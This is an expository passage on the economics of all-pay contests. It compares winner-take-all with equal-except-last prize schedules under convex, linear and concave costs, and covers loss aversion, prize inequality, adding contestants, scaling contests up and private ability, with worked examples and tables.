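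In the three-player contest with a capacity of t = 0.25, expected effort is about 0.167 under winner-take-all and 0.215 under equal-except-last, ignoring the small ε terms. With a set-up cost of 0.25, it is 0.167 under winner-take-all and 0.118 under equal-except-last. Breakthrough costs are neither convex nor concave, and the better prize rule depends on where the threshold is. If a breakthrough costs 0.25, a player makes one with probability 0.50 under winner-take-all and 0.71 under equal-except-last. If it costs 0.49, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.14.

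Spending here has the same distribution that effort had when spending equaled effort, so it is larger in the convex order under winner-take-all than under equal-except-last. Equal-except-last therefore produces at least as much expected effort as winner-take-all for every convex cost function, and at most as much for every concave one.

Every division of a fixed budget among the ranks above last gives the same average spending. Two distributions with the same mean cannot be ranked by first-order dominance unless they are identical, and different prize schedules produce different distributions of spending. The rule therefore implies that every change in the division of a fixed budget lowers expected effort for some increasing cost function. Because the means are equal, a change that raises expected effort for all convex costs must lower it, or at best leave it unchanged, for all concave ones.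 Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, showed that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort when costs are convex.

An organiser who knows the cost function can compare two distributions of spending even if neither second-order dominates the other. Each distribution then gives higher expected effort under some convex cost function, but the organiser can calculate expected effort for the actual one.

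The rule also concerns expected effort, and other objectives can reverse the ranking. With cost x², average effort is higher under equal-except-last, but the highest of the three efforts averages 0.75 under winner-take-all and only 0.67 under equal-except-last. When costs are convex, second-order dominance of spending carries over to effort, so it also ranks the two contests by expected lowest effort, though not by expected highest effort.

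### Where spending depends on costs

The derivation assumed that players are identical, that effort alone determines rank, and that spending does not depend on the cost function.

If one player's effort costs twice as much as another's, the player who spends more may have exerted less effort, so spending no longer determines rank. Some of the argument still holds when the players' costs are multiples of a common function, such as c(x) and 2c(x). We can then treat c(x) as the choice variable and compare each player's distribution of it under two sets of rules. But c(x) is no longer what every player spends, and its average need not be 1/n.

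Noise causes a different problem. In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power R, so more effort makes winning more likely but not certain. A larger R makes the outcome depend more on effort and less on luck. Suppose effort x costs x raised to a power γ. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) uses the substitution y = xᵞ, which makes the cost linear but changes the exponent in the winning probability from R to R/γ. The curvature of the original cost function therefore still matters, because γ now affects how much the outcome depends on luck.

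Spending then depends on the cost function. When two identical players compete for a prize of 1 with R = 1, and both choose the same y, a small increase in y raises a player's chance of winning at the rate 1/(4γy). This rate equals the marginal cost of 1 when y = 1/(4γ), so each player spends 1/4 when cost is linear and 1/8 when it is quadratic. Without noise, each would spend 1/2 on average in both cases.

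Private information about ability also changes the analysis. *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) notes that when players privately know their own marginal costs, winner-take-all maximises expected effort for a fixed budget even if cost is linear in effort. With identical players and linear costs, by contrast, average effort doesn't depend on how the budget is divided among the ranks above last. If players can choose how risky their performance is as well as how hard to work, their spending can vary with the shape of c.

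### An organiser who does not know the cost function

An organiser may have to set prizes without knowing how quickly effort becomes more costly. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, solve this problem for convex costs by analysing spending instead of effort. Their players are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each player compares the prize they win with the other prizes their effort might have won.

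Suppose there are only two prize levels, b and b + d, and a player wins the higher one with probability P. The expected benefit is

b + [P − θP(1 − P)]d.

The number θ measures the strength of loss aversion, and P(1 − P) is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely. For a general prize schedule, Ryvkin and Wu apply the same adjustment to the probability of finishing k-th or better, for every k. The adjusted benefit function depends on the prizes and θ but still not on c, so the equilibrium distributions of spending are again the same for every cost function.

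When loss aversion is moderate (θ ≤ 1), P − θP(1 − P) increases with P, and the equilibrium has the same form as before. A higher θ lowers spending at every quantile, which is a first-order decrease. By the first part of the rule, stronger loss aversion in this range reduces expected effort for any cost function.

Under moderate loss aversion, equal-except-last maximises expected effort for every convex cost function. Ryvkin and Wu's proof starts with schedules that divide the budget equally among the top r ranks. Adding one more rank to the division, as long as last place still gets nothing, never lowers the integral of the spending quantile function from 0 to p, for any p. The quantile function for any other schedule that gives last place nothing is a weighted average of the quantile functions for these equal divisions. Spending under equal-except-last therefore second-order dominates spending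 under every other such schedule, and the second part of the rule gives the result for effort.

With loss aversion, average spending is also no longer equal across prize schedules. With three players and θ = 1, each spends 0.267 on average under equal-except-last, compared with 0.2 under winner-take-all.

In Ryvkin and Wu's main problem, the organiser knows that the cost function c is convex and that someone whose spending was uniform from 0 to 1 would produce average effort of at least A. The organiser judges each schedule by expected effort under the worst cost function that meets these conditions. Effort is an increasing concave function h(s) of spending s, and such functions are mixtures of functions of the form min(s, t), so finding the worst case reduces to finding the worst capacity t. Under the best schedule, the worst case is a linear cost, with h(s) = 2As, so the schedule guarantees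 expected effort of 2A times average spending.

Without loss aversion, this worst-case criterion may not distinguish between the prize rules. In the three-player contest, a linear cost is also the worst case for winner-take-all, and winner-take-all and equal-except-last both guarantee 2A/3. The better argument for equal-except-last in that case is that it does at least as well as winner-take-all for each convex cost function.

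When θ exceeds 1, a small chance of the higher prize is worse for a player than no chance, because the prospect of disappointment outweighs the expected gain. Some players then stay out and get a payoff of zero. The best schedule in the worst-case problem still gives equal prizes to every rank except the last, but last place now receives a positive prize too. With m = (θ − 1)²/(4θ), last place gets m/(n − 1 + nm) and every other rank gets (1 + m)/(n − 1 + nm). For three players, the formulas give the following values.

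| θ | First and second prize, each | Last prize | Probability of entering | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.866 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.182 | 0.775 | 0.169 |

The entry probability makes players indifferent between entering and staying out. At θ = 2, an entrant who spends nothing finishes above anyone who stays out, and so wins one of the higher prizes with probability 1 − 0.866², or 0.25. Since the last prize is 1/19 and the gap between the prizes is 8/19, the entrant's expected benefit is 1/19 + [0.25 − 2(0.25)(0.75)] × 8/19, which equals zero.

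A larger last prize would make entry more attractive but leave less money for the gap that motivates effort. Ryvkin and Wu conclude that an organiser should not try to get everyone to take part when loss aversion is strong. Strong loss aversion can produce several symmetric equilibria, and they optimistically judge each schedule by the one with the highest expected effort. Their guarantee therefore protects the organiser against an unfavourable cost function, but not against players settling on a less productive equilibrium.

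## More unequal prizes with a fixed budget

Winner-take-all and equal-except-last are the two extreme ways to divide a prize budget when last place gets nothing. Most contests fall in between. For example, a sales manager might give half the bonus pool to the best seller, 30% to the second and 20% to the third. Fang and colleagues showed how effort changes as an organiser moves between these extremes, and Kim and colleagues restated the result in terms of stochastic orders.

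Schedule w is more unequal than schedule v if their totals are equal and, for every k, the top k prizes sum to at least as much under w as under v. Mathematicians say that w majorizes v. With four players, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) is more unequal than (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), because its running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, against 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Some pairs have no ranking because neither schedule has the larger sum for every k. The schedule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) has a larger first prize than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but its top two prizes have a smaller sum.

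Suppose that identical players compete in an all-pay contest, that last place gets nothing, and that w is more unequal than v. In the symmetric equilibrium:

- if costs are concave, effort is larger under w in the increasing convex order;
- if costs are convex, effort under v second-order dominates effort under w;
- if costs are linear, effort is larger under w in the convex order, so it has the same average but is more spread out.

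Average effort therefore rises with prize inequality when costs are concave and falls when they are convex. Barut and Kovenock (1998) had earlier analysed the linear case in *The symmetric multiple prize all-pay auction with complete information*.

### Why the theorem holds

Let φₖ(q) be the weight on prize vₖ in the benefit function Φ(q), which is the probability of finishing exactly k-th. If the organiser moves an amount δ from rank j to a higher rank i, then Φ(q) changes by

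δ[φᵢ(q) − φⱼ(q)].

The ratio φᵢ(q)/φⱼ(q) is a constant times (q/(1 − q))^(j − i). It rises from zero towards infinity as q goes from 0 to 1, so it equals 1 exactly once. The transfer therefore lowers the expected prize of a player who is unlikely to beat any given rival, and raises it for one who is likely to. If the money moves up by one place, from rank k + 1 to rank k, the two benefit functions cross at q = 1 − k/n, whatever the amount. With ten players, moving money from second place to first reduces spending at every quantile below 0.9.

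Spending has quantile function Φ. Its mean is still 1/n after the transfer, but it becomes larger in the convex order by the single-crossing test.

Let w be any schedule more unequal than v, and let Dₖ be the sum of the top k prizes under w minus the sum of the top k prizes under v. Moving Dₖ from rank k + 1 to rank k, for every k, turns v into w. None of these moves lowers the integral of Φ from p to 1, for any p, and none changes the integral over the whole range. The same is therefore true of all the moves combined, so spending is larger in the convex order under w than under v.

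After several transfers, the quantile functions may cross more than once. For example, if there are seven players and the prize schedule is (0.27, 0.27, 0.14, 0.14, 0.09, 0.09, 0), and the organiser moves 0.04 from second place to first and another 0.04 from sixth to fifth, the quantile functions before and after the change cross three times. The convex order still ranks the two distributions, but the single-crossing test does not apply to them directly.

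Converting spending into effort preserves the second-order dominance of the less spread-out distribution when costs are convex, and the increasing convex order when costs are concave. If the curvature is strict, average effort changes strictly whenever the prizes do. Winner-take-all is therefore the only schedule that maximises average effort under strictly concave costs, and equal-except-last is the only one that does so under strictly convex costs.

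Kim and colleagues give a shorter proof by contradiction, which works with effort directly. After a single transfer up the ranking, the cdfs of effort cross once. Suppose costs are concave and the transfer lowers average effort. By the single-crossing test, the old distribution of effort then second-order dominates the new one. Since cost is an increasing concave function of effort, players must have spent more on average before the transfer. But average spending is 1/n in both cases, so average effort cannot fall. The other half of the single-crossing test then gives the increasing convex order. The argument for convex costs is similar.

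The intuition is that unequal prizes encourage players to "swing for the fences", which makes their effort more spread out. When costs are convex, more spread-out effort has a higher total cost for the same average. Players' total cost is no higher than before, so their average effort must fall.

### Costs that depend on the whole distribution

The argument extends beyond ordinary cost functions. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes the common mechanism as a mean-preserving spread in marginal costs, which raises or lowers output depending on the curvature of the relationship between marginal cost and performance.

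In Whitmeyer's model, each player chooses a distribution of performance and bears a cost that depends on the whole distribution. For rank-order contests the cost is Υ(z), where z is the average of some function γ(x) of performance x, and Υ is convex. The marginal cost of putting probability on performance x is then Υ′(z)γ(x). A laboratory that runs several ambitious projects at once might face such costs, because each project leaves less staff and equipment for the others.

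In equilibrium, this marginal cost equals the expected prize at every performance level that players use, so Φ(F(x)) = Υ′(z)γ(x). Averaging both sides gives 1/n = zΥ′(z), so z does not depend on how the organiser divides the budget. More unequal prizes therefore spread marginal costs around an unchanged mean, just as they spread spending in the ordinary contest. If γ is concave, performance rises in the increasing convex order.

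For example, let n = 3, γ(x) = √x and Υ(z) = 2z + 4.5z². Then z = 1/9 and Υ′(z) = 3 under every schedule the theorem covers, and performance at quantile q is x = (Φ(q)/3)². Average performance is 0.022 under winner-take-all and 0.016 with prizes of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Whitmeyer's theorem requires first prize to be strictly larger than second, so it does not cover the equal-except-last schedule when there are three or more players.

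### The three-player contest in full

With three players and nothing for last place, the first prize v₁ determines the whole schedule, and

Φ(q) = 2(1 − v₁)q + (3v₁ − 2)q².

This reduces to q² for winner-take-all (v₁ = 1) and q − q²/2 for equal-except-last (v₁ = ½). With prizes of ⅔, ⅓ and 0, Φ(q) = 2q/3, so spending is uniformly distributed between 0 and ⅔. Kim and colleagues show in their 2023 draft that raising the first prize by δ changes Φ by δq(3q − 2), which is zero at q = ⅔. All the schedules therefore give spending of 4/9 at that quantile.

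Setting Φ(F(x)) = c(x) gives the cdf of effort. Under winner-take-all it is

F(x) = √c(x), up to the effort that costs 1,

and under equal-except-last it is

F(x) = 1 − √(1 − 2c(x)), up to the effort that costs ½.

Both probabilities equal ⅔ when c(x) = 4/9. They cross at an effort of ⅔ if c(x) = x², 4/9 if c(x) = x and about 0.20 if c(x) = √x. Because they cross at a probability of ⅔ for every cost function, neither rule can first-order dominate the other.

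The table adds the intermediate schedule to the two extremes. "Highest" and "lowest" are the expected highest and lowest of the three efforts.

| Cost of effort x | Measure of effort | Winner-take-all | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | Equal-except-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | Average | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.555 |
| | Highest | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| | Lowest | 0.250 | 0.373 | 0.417 |
| x (linear) | Average | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
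| | Highest | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| | Lowest | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| √x (concave) | Average | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.133 |
| | Highest | 0.429 | 0.267 | 0.207 |
| | Lowest | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.057 |

Average effort is the integral of c⁻¹(Φ(q)) over q. For c(x) = x², effort under winner-take-all is √(q²) = q, which averages ½. Under equal-except-last it is √(q − q²/2), which averages π/(4√2), or about 0.555. For c(x) = √x, effort is the square of spending, so average effort is the integral of q⁴, which is 1/5, under winner-take-all, and the integral of (q − q²/2)², which is 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/20 = 2/15, under equal-except-last.

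Under quadratic costs, moving from winner-take-all to prizes of ⅔ and ⅓ raises average effort by 0.044. Moving from there to an equal split between the top two raises it by only another 0.011.

### The average entry and the best entry

With quadratic costs, switching from equal-except-last to winner-take-all lowers average effort by 10% but raises the expected highest effort by 12%. The sponsor of a design competition who builds only the best entry would therefore choose winner-take-all, while a firm that sells everything its three workers produce would choose equal-except-last.

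Under linear or concave costs, these two organisers' goals do not conflict. More unequal prizes raise effort in the increasing convex order, so neither average effort nor expected highest effort can fall. Kim and colleagues prove that the highest effort also rises in the same order, so an organiser who values an outstanding entry disproportionately more than a good one would favour the more unequal schedule too.

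With convex costs, the extra spread raises the expected highest effort while the lower average reduces it, and the cost function determines which effect is larger. The effect of the spread is larger with c(x) = x², but it can be smaller when players have a nearly fixed capacity. Suppose effort equals spending up to 0.25 and then barely increases. The expected highest effort is about 0.249 under equal-except-last and 0.238 under winner-take-all. Spending above 0.25 adds almost no effort, so the main risk for the organiser is that all three players draw low efforts. Equal-except-last gives the higher expected highest effort until capacity reaches about 0.53.

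Concave costs can also reverse the ranking by expected lowest effort. In the table, equal-except-last has the higher expected lowest effort in every case. But if players must spend ½ before they produce anything, nobody produces anything under equal-except-last, because spending there never exceeds ½. Winner-take-all then has the higher expected lowest effort too.

An organiser may also want to use every entry but value entries in a way that is not proportional to effort. Let u(x) be the value of an entry made with effort x, where u is increasing. The expected value of an entry is E[u(h(S))], where S is spending and h(s) is the effort that spending s produces, so the curvature of u(h(s)) determines whether prize inequality helps. With costs of x² and a value of x³, this function is s^1.5, which is convex. Each entry is then worth 0.25 on average under winner-take-all and 0.21 under equal-except-last,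 even though average effort is lower under winner-take-all. With costs of √x and a value of √x, the value of an entry equals the player's spending and averages a third under every schedule. The organiser therefore needs to know whether value is a convex function of cost, and knowing that costs are convex in effort is not enough.

### Costs that are neither convex nor concave

A cost function can be convex over some efforts and concave over others. A student may find the first hours of study easy and the next ones tiring, then find progress easier once the subject makes sense. More unequal prizes still make spending more dispersed, but this may raise or lower average effort. Kim and colleagues note that the best prize schedule then depends on the detailed shape of the cost function, and their 2023 draft adds that the best schedule may be neither of the two extremes.

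An example with two breakthroughs shows how an intermediate prize schedule can be best. Suppose a player who spends more than 0.1 completes a prototype, a player who spends more than 0.55 also completes a finished product, and other spending adds almost nothing. Each breakthrough counts as one unit of effort.

| | Winner-take-all | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | Equal-except-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a prototype | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.894 |
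| Probability of a finished product | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Expected number of stages completed | 0.942 | 1.025 | 0.894 |

Equal-except-last gives the best chance of a prototype, but no player spends enough to finish a product. Under winner-take-all, players can finish a product, but many achieve nothing. The intermediate schedule loses little at the first threshold, the prototype, and gets most of the available gain at the second, the finished product. Equal-except-last would be best if no schedule could get a player to the second threshold, and winner-take-all would be best if there were no first threshold.

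### Grading, promotion and dismissal

Fang and colleagues argue that, in the convex case, softer grading curves and less high-powered promotion systems can both reduce inequality and increase output, although critics often see them as signs of laxity or cronyism. They also find their results consistent with firms that pay people much the same and dismiss the worst performers. Their advice to hold promotion contests within divisions concerns the size of a contest as well as its prizes. In a 2017 abstract, they cited empirical evidence on the mean and variability of effort that fits the theory, and offered a rationale for highly competitive contests.

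Egalitarian pay with dismissal is the closest match, since it is roughly equal-except-last. The threat to the person at the bottom is essential. If last place earns a positive prize vₙ, each player can get vₙ without doing anything, and average spending falls to 1/n − vₙ. Moving δ from last place to rank i raises spending at quantile q by

δ[1 + φᵢ(q) − φₙ(q)],

which is never negative because φₙ(q) is a probability. This is a first-order increase, so it raises effort for every cost function, convex ones included. At the other extreme, equal prizes for everyone produce no effort at all. The theorem therefore supports softening the competition among the ranks above the bottom, but it gives no support to a class in which everyone gets an A. Strong loss aversion complicates the advice about the bottom. In Ryvkin and Wu's worst-case problem, the best schedule approaches an equal division among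 all ranks as loss aversion grows without limit.

The theorem fits grading less well. A firm can decide what each rank earns, but a school awards letters, whose value depends partly on what employers infer from them. The theorem assumes that students are identical, in which case employers learn nothing about ability from a grade, and it is not obvious why they would pay for it. The theorem no longer applies if students differ. Baranski and Goel (2024) call the assumption that everyone's ability is known quite restrictive for this reason. Goel found that when each person's productivity is known only to them, moving value from one intermediate prize to a better one can lower effort among the most and least productive while raising it among those in the middle. A softer curve could then encourage some students and discourage others.

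Promotions depend on luck as well as effort, and this can reverse the recommendation. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) found that winner-take-all maximises total effort when the random shocks to performance have light tails, meaning that extreme luck is very rare, and that sharing prizes is better when the tails are heavy. They recommend rewarding everyone but the last when shocks follow a power law, as sales of creative products may. First place then usually goes to someone who was extremely lucky, so working a little harder hardly changes who wins, but it has more effect on who comes last. Kim and colleagues point out that costs in this model are always convex. A firm with convex costs and identical workers that cares only about total effort could therefore still do best with a single large prize.

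A firm may also be able to choose how closely rank follows performance. Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, showed that ranking performance too accurately can reduce output when contestants are identical. Inaccurate ranking mutes competition, as more equal prizes do. Letina, Liu and Netzer, in *Optimal Contest Design*, let the organiser choose both the prizes and the rule for awarding them based on a possibly noisy signal of effort. The best contests combine the least competitive prizes with a rule of intermediate competitiveness. If the signal is not too noisy, an all-pay auction with a cap achieves the optimum. Players cannot get ahead by bidding above the cap, so they have no incentive to make the very high efforts that convex costs make wasteful. This result supports equal-except-last more strongly than the theorem alone does, because the organiser could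 have softened competition through the award rule instead and still keeps all prizes but the last equal.

Finally, firms use promotions to find able people, which a model with identical workers leaves out. Fang and Noe (2021), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, argue that tougher competition can make this selection worse. When many people compete for a few promotions, they take large risks, which weakens the link between performance and ability. Promoting more people, including some who are unlikely to deserve it, can reduce the risks they take and improve selection overall.

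## More contestants, larger budgets and larger contests

Fang and colleagues consider three ways to increase competition in a contest: making prizes more unequal, adding contestants, and scaling the contest up by multiplying the numbers of contestants and prizes by the same factor. They found that all three discourage individual effort when costs are convex. Adding a contestant lowers individual effort whatever the shape of costs, but concave costs reverse the effects of prize inequality and scaling on average effort. Total effort can rise even when every contestant works less.

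As before, players are identical and rank depends only on effort, so effort has quantile function Q(p) = c⁻¹(Φ(p)). The prizes no longer have to sum to one.

### A larger budget or cheaper effort

If the organiser multiplies every prize by λ > 1, the benefit function becomes λΦ and effort at quantile p rises from c⁻¹(Φ(p)) to c⁻¹(λΦ(p)). The effort distribution therefore increases in first-order stochastic dominance for every cost function, so average, highest, lowest and total effort all rise in expectation.

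Dividing the cost of every effort level by λ has the same effect on effort as multiplying the budget by λ, because c(x)/λ = Φ and c(x) = λΦ have the same solution. However, spending rises by the factor λ when the budget does, but stays the same when the cost of effort falls, because players use the whole saving to work harder. If a funding agency halved the cost of preparing grant applications, applicants would submit more elaborate applications and be no better off.

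The curvature of the cost function affects only the size of the increase. Doubling the budget multiplies effort at every quantile by √2 if c(x) = x², by 2 if cost is linear, and by 4 if c(x) = √x.

To raise effort, the extra money has to go to ranks above the last. Raising any of those prizes raises Φ at every q strictly between 0 and 1, since a player at such a q has some chance of finishing in each rank. Raising only the last prize lowers effort, and raising every prize by the same amount leaves effort unchanged.

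A larger budget may also fail to produce a first-order increase if the organiser changes how it is divided. Suppose three players share a budget of 1 under equal-except-last, and the organiser switches to a single prize of B. Spending at quantile q changes from q − q²/2 to Bq², which is lower whenever q is below 1/(B + ½). With B = 2, spending falls in the lowest 40% of the distribution even though average spending doubles. No finite first prize eliminates this fall, because a player who is unlikely to beat either rival gains little from a first prize of any size. If players have a nearly fixed capacity of 0.1, average effort drops from 0.095 to 0.085 despite the doubled budget.

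### One more contestant

Now let a newcomer join n players while the prizes stay the same, so that the new last place pays nothing. A player who would have finished k-th keeps that rank by beating the newcomer and otherwise drops one place. For a player who beats each rival with probability q, the expected prize therefore falls by

(1 − q) · Σ φₖ(q)(vₖ − vₖ₊₁),

summed over the original n ranks, with vₙ₊₁ = 0. The fall is positive at every q strictly between 0 and 1, so each player's effort falls in the first-order sense for any cost function. In their 2017 abstract, Fang and colleagues described the effect of competition under convex costs as lower effort on average and in the second-order sense. For entry, both the assumption and the conclusion can be improved: costs need not be convex, and effort falls at every quantile.

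For example, with a single prize of 1, adding a third player changes Φ from q to q², so median spending falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The result requires that the last-place prize was zero before the newcomer arrived. Two salespeople who each get a bonus of ½ regardless of performance have no reason to work. If a third joins and there are still only two bonuses, one of the three will get no bonus, and each now exerts effort of 1/3 on average.

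Spending still falls when the same budget is spread over more ranks. Under equal-except-last, spending at quantile p is the integral of tⁿ⁻² from 1 − p to 1. Adding a player raises the exponent by one, which lowers the integral for every p between 0 and 1.

To keep individual effort unchanged, the organiser needs more money. With three players, prizes of 1, ½ and 0 give Φ(q) = q² + q(1 − q) = q, exactly as in the two-player contest for a prize of 1. For a contest growing from n to n + 1 players, the k-th of the new prizes should be

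[(k − 1)vₖ₋₁ + (n − k + 1)vₖ]/n.

When a contest grows from n to n + 1 players, the organiser can adjust the prizes so that the distribution of effort stays the same under any cost function. The new k-th prize is what the player in k-th place would win on average if the organiser removed one of the other n players at random and paid the old prizes to those who remained. The removed player had finished ahead with probability (k − 1)/n, in which case the k-th player moves up a place. Each player in effect still faces n − 1 rivals, so the benefit function does not change. The budget rises by the factor (n + 1)/n, which keeps prize money per head constant.

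### The best effort and the sum of efforts

With more contestants, each works less, but the organiser gets more draws from the distribution. For the highest effort under winner-take-all, the first effect always outweighs the second. Each player's effort has cdf c(x)^(1/(n − 1)), so the highest of n efforts has cdf

c(x)^(n/(n − 1)).

The exponent in the cdf of the highest effort is 2 with two players, 3/2 with three and 4/3 with four, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Since c(x) lies between 0 and 1 over the range of efforts, a smaller exponent makes the cdf larger. Each new contestant therefore lowers the highest effort in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, whatever the cost function. The sponsor of a design competition who builds only the best entry does best to invite exactly two designers. As the number of players grows without limit, the cdf of the highest effort approaches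 c(x), which is the cdf of a randomly chosen player's effort in the two-player contest.

By contrast, the direction in which total effort changes depends on the curvature of costs. The table gives expected values when the prize is worth 1 and the winner takes all.

| Cost of effort x | Measure of effort | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | Average | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0 |
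| | Highest | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.690 | 0.667 |
| | Total | 1.333 | 1.500 | 1.818 | 2 |
| x (linear) | Average | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0 |
| | Highest | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| | Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √x (concave) | Average | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0 |
| | Highest | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| | Total | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.500 |

Total spending equals the prize in every column, but the amount of effort that spending produces varies. Suppose three candidates could compete, and the organiser either admits all of them or excludes one at random. Average spending per candidate is 1/3 in both cases. With one excluded, the quantile function of a candidate's spending is 0 up to p = 1/3 and (3p − 1)/2 above that. With all three competing, it is p², which is higher below p = ½ and lower above it. By the single-crossing test, excluding one candidate makes spending larger in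 the convex order. This extra spread lowers total effort if costs are convex and raises it if costs are concave, so total effort is higher with three competitors in the first case and with two in the second. The same result holds for any number of players and any fixed prizes that leave last place with nothing.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, derived total bids when a bid of x costs the bidder x². Two bidders bid 4/3 in total for an object worth 1, and the total approaches 2 as the number of bidders grows. Bidders still don't lose on average, because their costs are lower than their bids. If a bid of x costs x raised to a power γ, total bids are nγ/(n + γ − 1), which approaches γ as n grows, so they can reach any multiple of the prize's value when γ and n are large enough. Vartiainen notes that the total can be a seller's revenue or a loss of resources.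 An auctioneer whose bidders have convex costs would welcome more of them, while a government worried about the time firms spend on lobbying might want fewer.

With quadratic costs and ten players, total effort is about 3.13 when the prize is split equally among all but the last-placed player, compared with 1.82 under winner-take-all. The equal-except-last total grows roughly with the square root of the number of players, whereas the winner-take-all total never exceeds 2.

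When cost is neither convex nor concave, adding a contestant can raise or lower total effort. Suppose a research team makes a discovery only if it spends more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a third team raises the expected number of discoveries from 1.80 to 2.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it lowers the number from 1 to 0.88. The probability that at least one team makes a discovery falls in both cases, from 0.99 to 0.97 at the low threshold and from 0.75 to 0.65 at the high one. If the teams would all discover the same thing, the third team therefore makes things worse even at the low threshold, because the extra discoveries are duplicates.

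These comparisons assume that everyone uses the same strategy. In the asymmetric equilibrium where the third player stays out, entry changes nothing. Baye and colleagues also describe intermediate equilibria, which carry over to spending under any cost function that all players share. In one of them, the third player spends nothing half of the time and at least ¼ otherwise. Total effort under quadratic costs is then about 1.46, compared with 1.33 when only two players are active and 1.50 in the symmetric equilibrium. The prediction that a newcomer discourages everyone therefore applies to the symmetric equilibrium, which seems more natural for anonymous entrants than for a newcomer facing two established rivals.

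Complete information matters too, since a bidder with a high private value may bid more when another rival arrives.

### Multiplying players and prizes together

Scaling up keeps the ratio of prizes to players fixed. Start with two players and one prize of 1, for which Φ(q) = q, and double everything. Four players now compete for two prizes of 1, and a player wins by beating at least two of three rivals, so

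Φ(q) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

Average spending is still ½ and spending still ranges from 0 to 1, but the new quantile function is below the old one for q < ½ and above it for q > ½. Spending is therefore larger in the convex order, and neither distribution first-order dominates the other. Average effort falls from 0.667 to 0.639 when c(x) = x² and rises from 0.333 to 0.371 when c(x) = √x.

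The increase in spread comes from greater prize inequality. Applying the formula for compensating prizes twice to the two-player contest gives four players prizes of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, which leave everyone's effort unchanged. The scaled contest has the same budget but pays 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it moves ⅓ from third place to second. The theorem on unequal prizes then gives the effect on effort. The argument extends to any prize schedule and scaling factor because the compensating prizes are averages of the scaled ones, and this averaging cannot make prizes more unequal.

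In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for contests in which players choose only how risky their performance is, where the equilibrium quantile function is a multiple of Φ. They explain the result by enlarging a two-player contest 100-fold, and the same explanation applies to spending. With 200 players and 100 prizes, a player still has to finish in the top half to win. If the other 199 drew their spending uniformly from 0 to 1, the amount needed to win would almost always be close to ½, so spending 0.6 would win almost for certain. That would be too profitable for uniform spending to be an equilibrium. Players must spend near 0 and near 1 more often, and in the middle only rarely.

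| | 2 players, 1 prize | 4 players, 2 prizes | 200 players, 100 prizes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending levels between 0.1 and 0.9 | 80% | 61% | 9% | 0 |
| Average effort, cost x² | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Average effort, cost x | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average effort, cost √x | 0.333 | 0.371 | 0.480 | 0.500 |

In the limit, half the players spend nothing and half spend the full value of a prize. With more than two prize levels, spending clusters at each level. Scaling up the three-player contest with prizes of ⅔, ⅓ and 0 eventually leaves a third of players spending each of those amounts. This happens because spending in a large contest determines rank almost exactly, and competition pushes each player's cost up to the prize for their rank. With quadratic costs, scaling up the contest lowers average effort from 0.544 to 0.465.

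Fang, Noe and Strack's recommendation to hold promotion contests within divisions rather than across the firm is an application of scaling. Merging the contests of two divisions, each with two employees and one promotion, creates a single contest with four employees and two promotions. With quadratic costs, the merger reduces total effort by about 4%, from 2.67 to 2.56. If the firm also replaces the two promotions with a single one worth 2, total effort falls to 2.26, so most of the reduction comes from concentrating the prizes.

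The small loss from the merger affects only a firm that values total output. The highest of the four efforts averages 0.889 with separate contests and 0.919 after the merger, because both arrangements give the firm four draws but the merged contest spreads them out more. Adding contestants to a contest with a single prize lowers the expected highest effort under every cost function, whereas merging contests raises it with quadratic costs and cannot lower it when costs are linear or concave.

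## Contests in which ability is private

On average, identical, risk-neutral players together spend the whole prize budget. If each player knows only their own ability, the more able ones keep part of what they win. How much they keep, and therefore total spending, depends on the prizes and the number of rivals. A change of rules can then shift both the average and the spread of the distribution of spending, and some of the rankings from the earlier contests no longer hold.

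### What able players keep

Take an all-pay auction for one object with n bidders, whose private values are drawn independently from a cdf F that starts at zero. If bids increase with value, a bidder with value v wins with probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. Let U(v) be this bidder's equilibrium payoff. Someone with the slightly higher value v + ε could copy the bid and get εF(v)ⁿ⁻¹ more, and a similar argument works in the other direction, so U rises at the rate F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value zero gets nothing. U(v) is therefore the integral of F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to v, and the bid is

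b(v) = vF(v)ⁿ⁻¹ − ∫ F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ ds, with s running from 0 to v.

*Large All-Pay Auctions with IPV Bidders* (Murto and Välimäki, 2017) starts from this formula. The first term is what the bidder wins on average, and the second is the surplus they keep.

With two bidders and values uniform from 0 to 1, the formula gives the bid v²/2 found earlier. A bidder with value v wins v² on average and spends half of it. Together, the two bidders spend 1/3 on average, which is half the winner's average value of 2/3.

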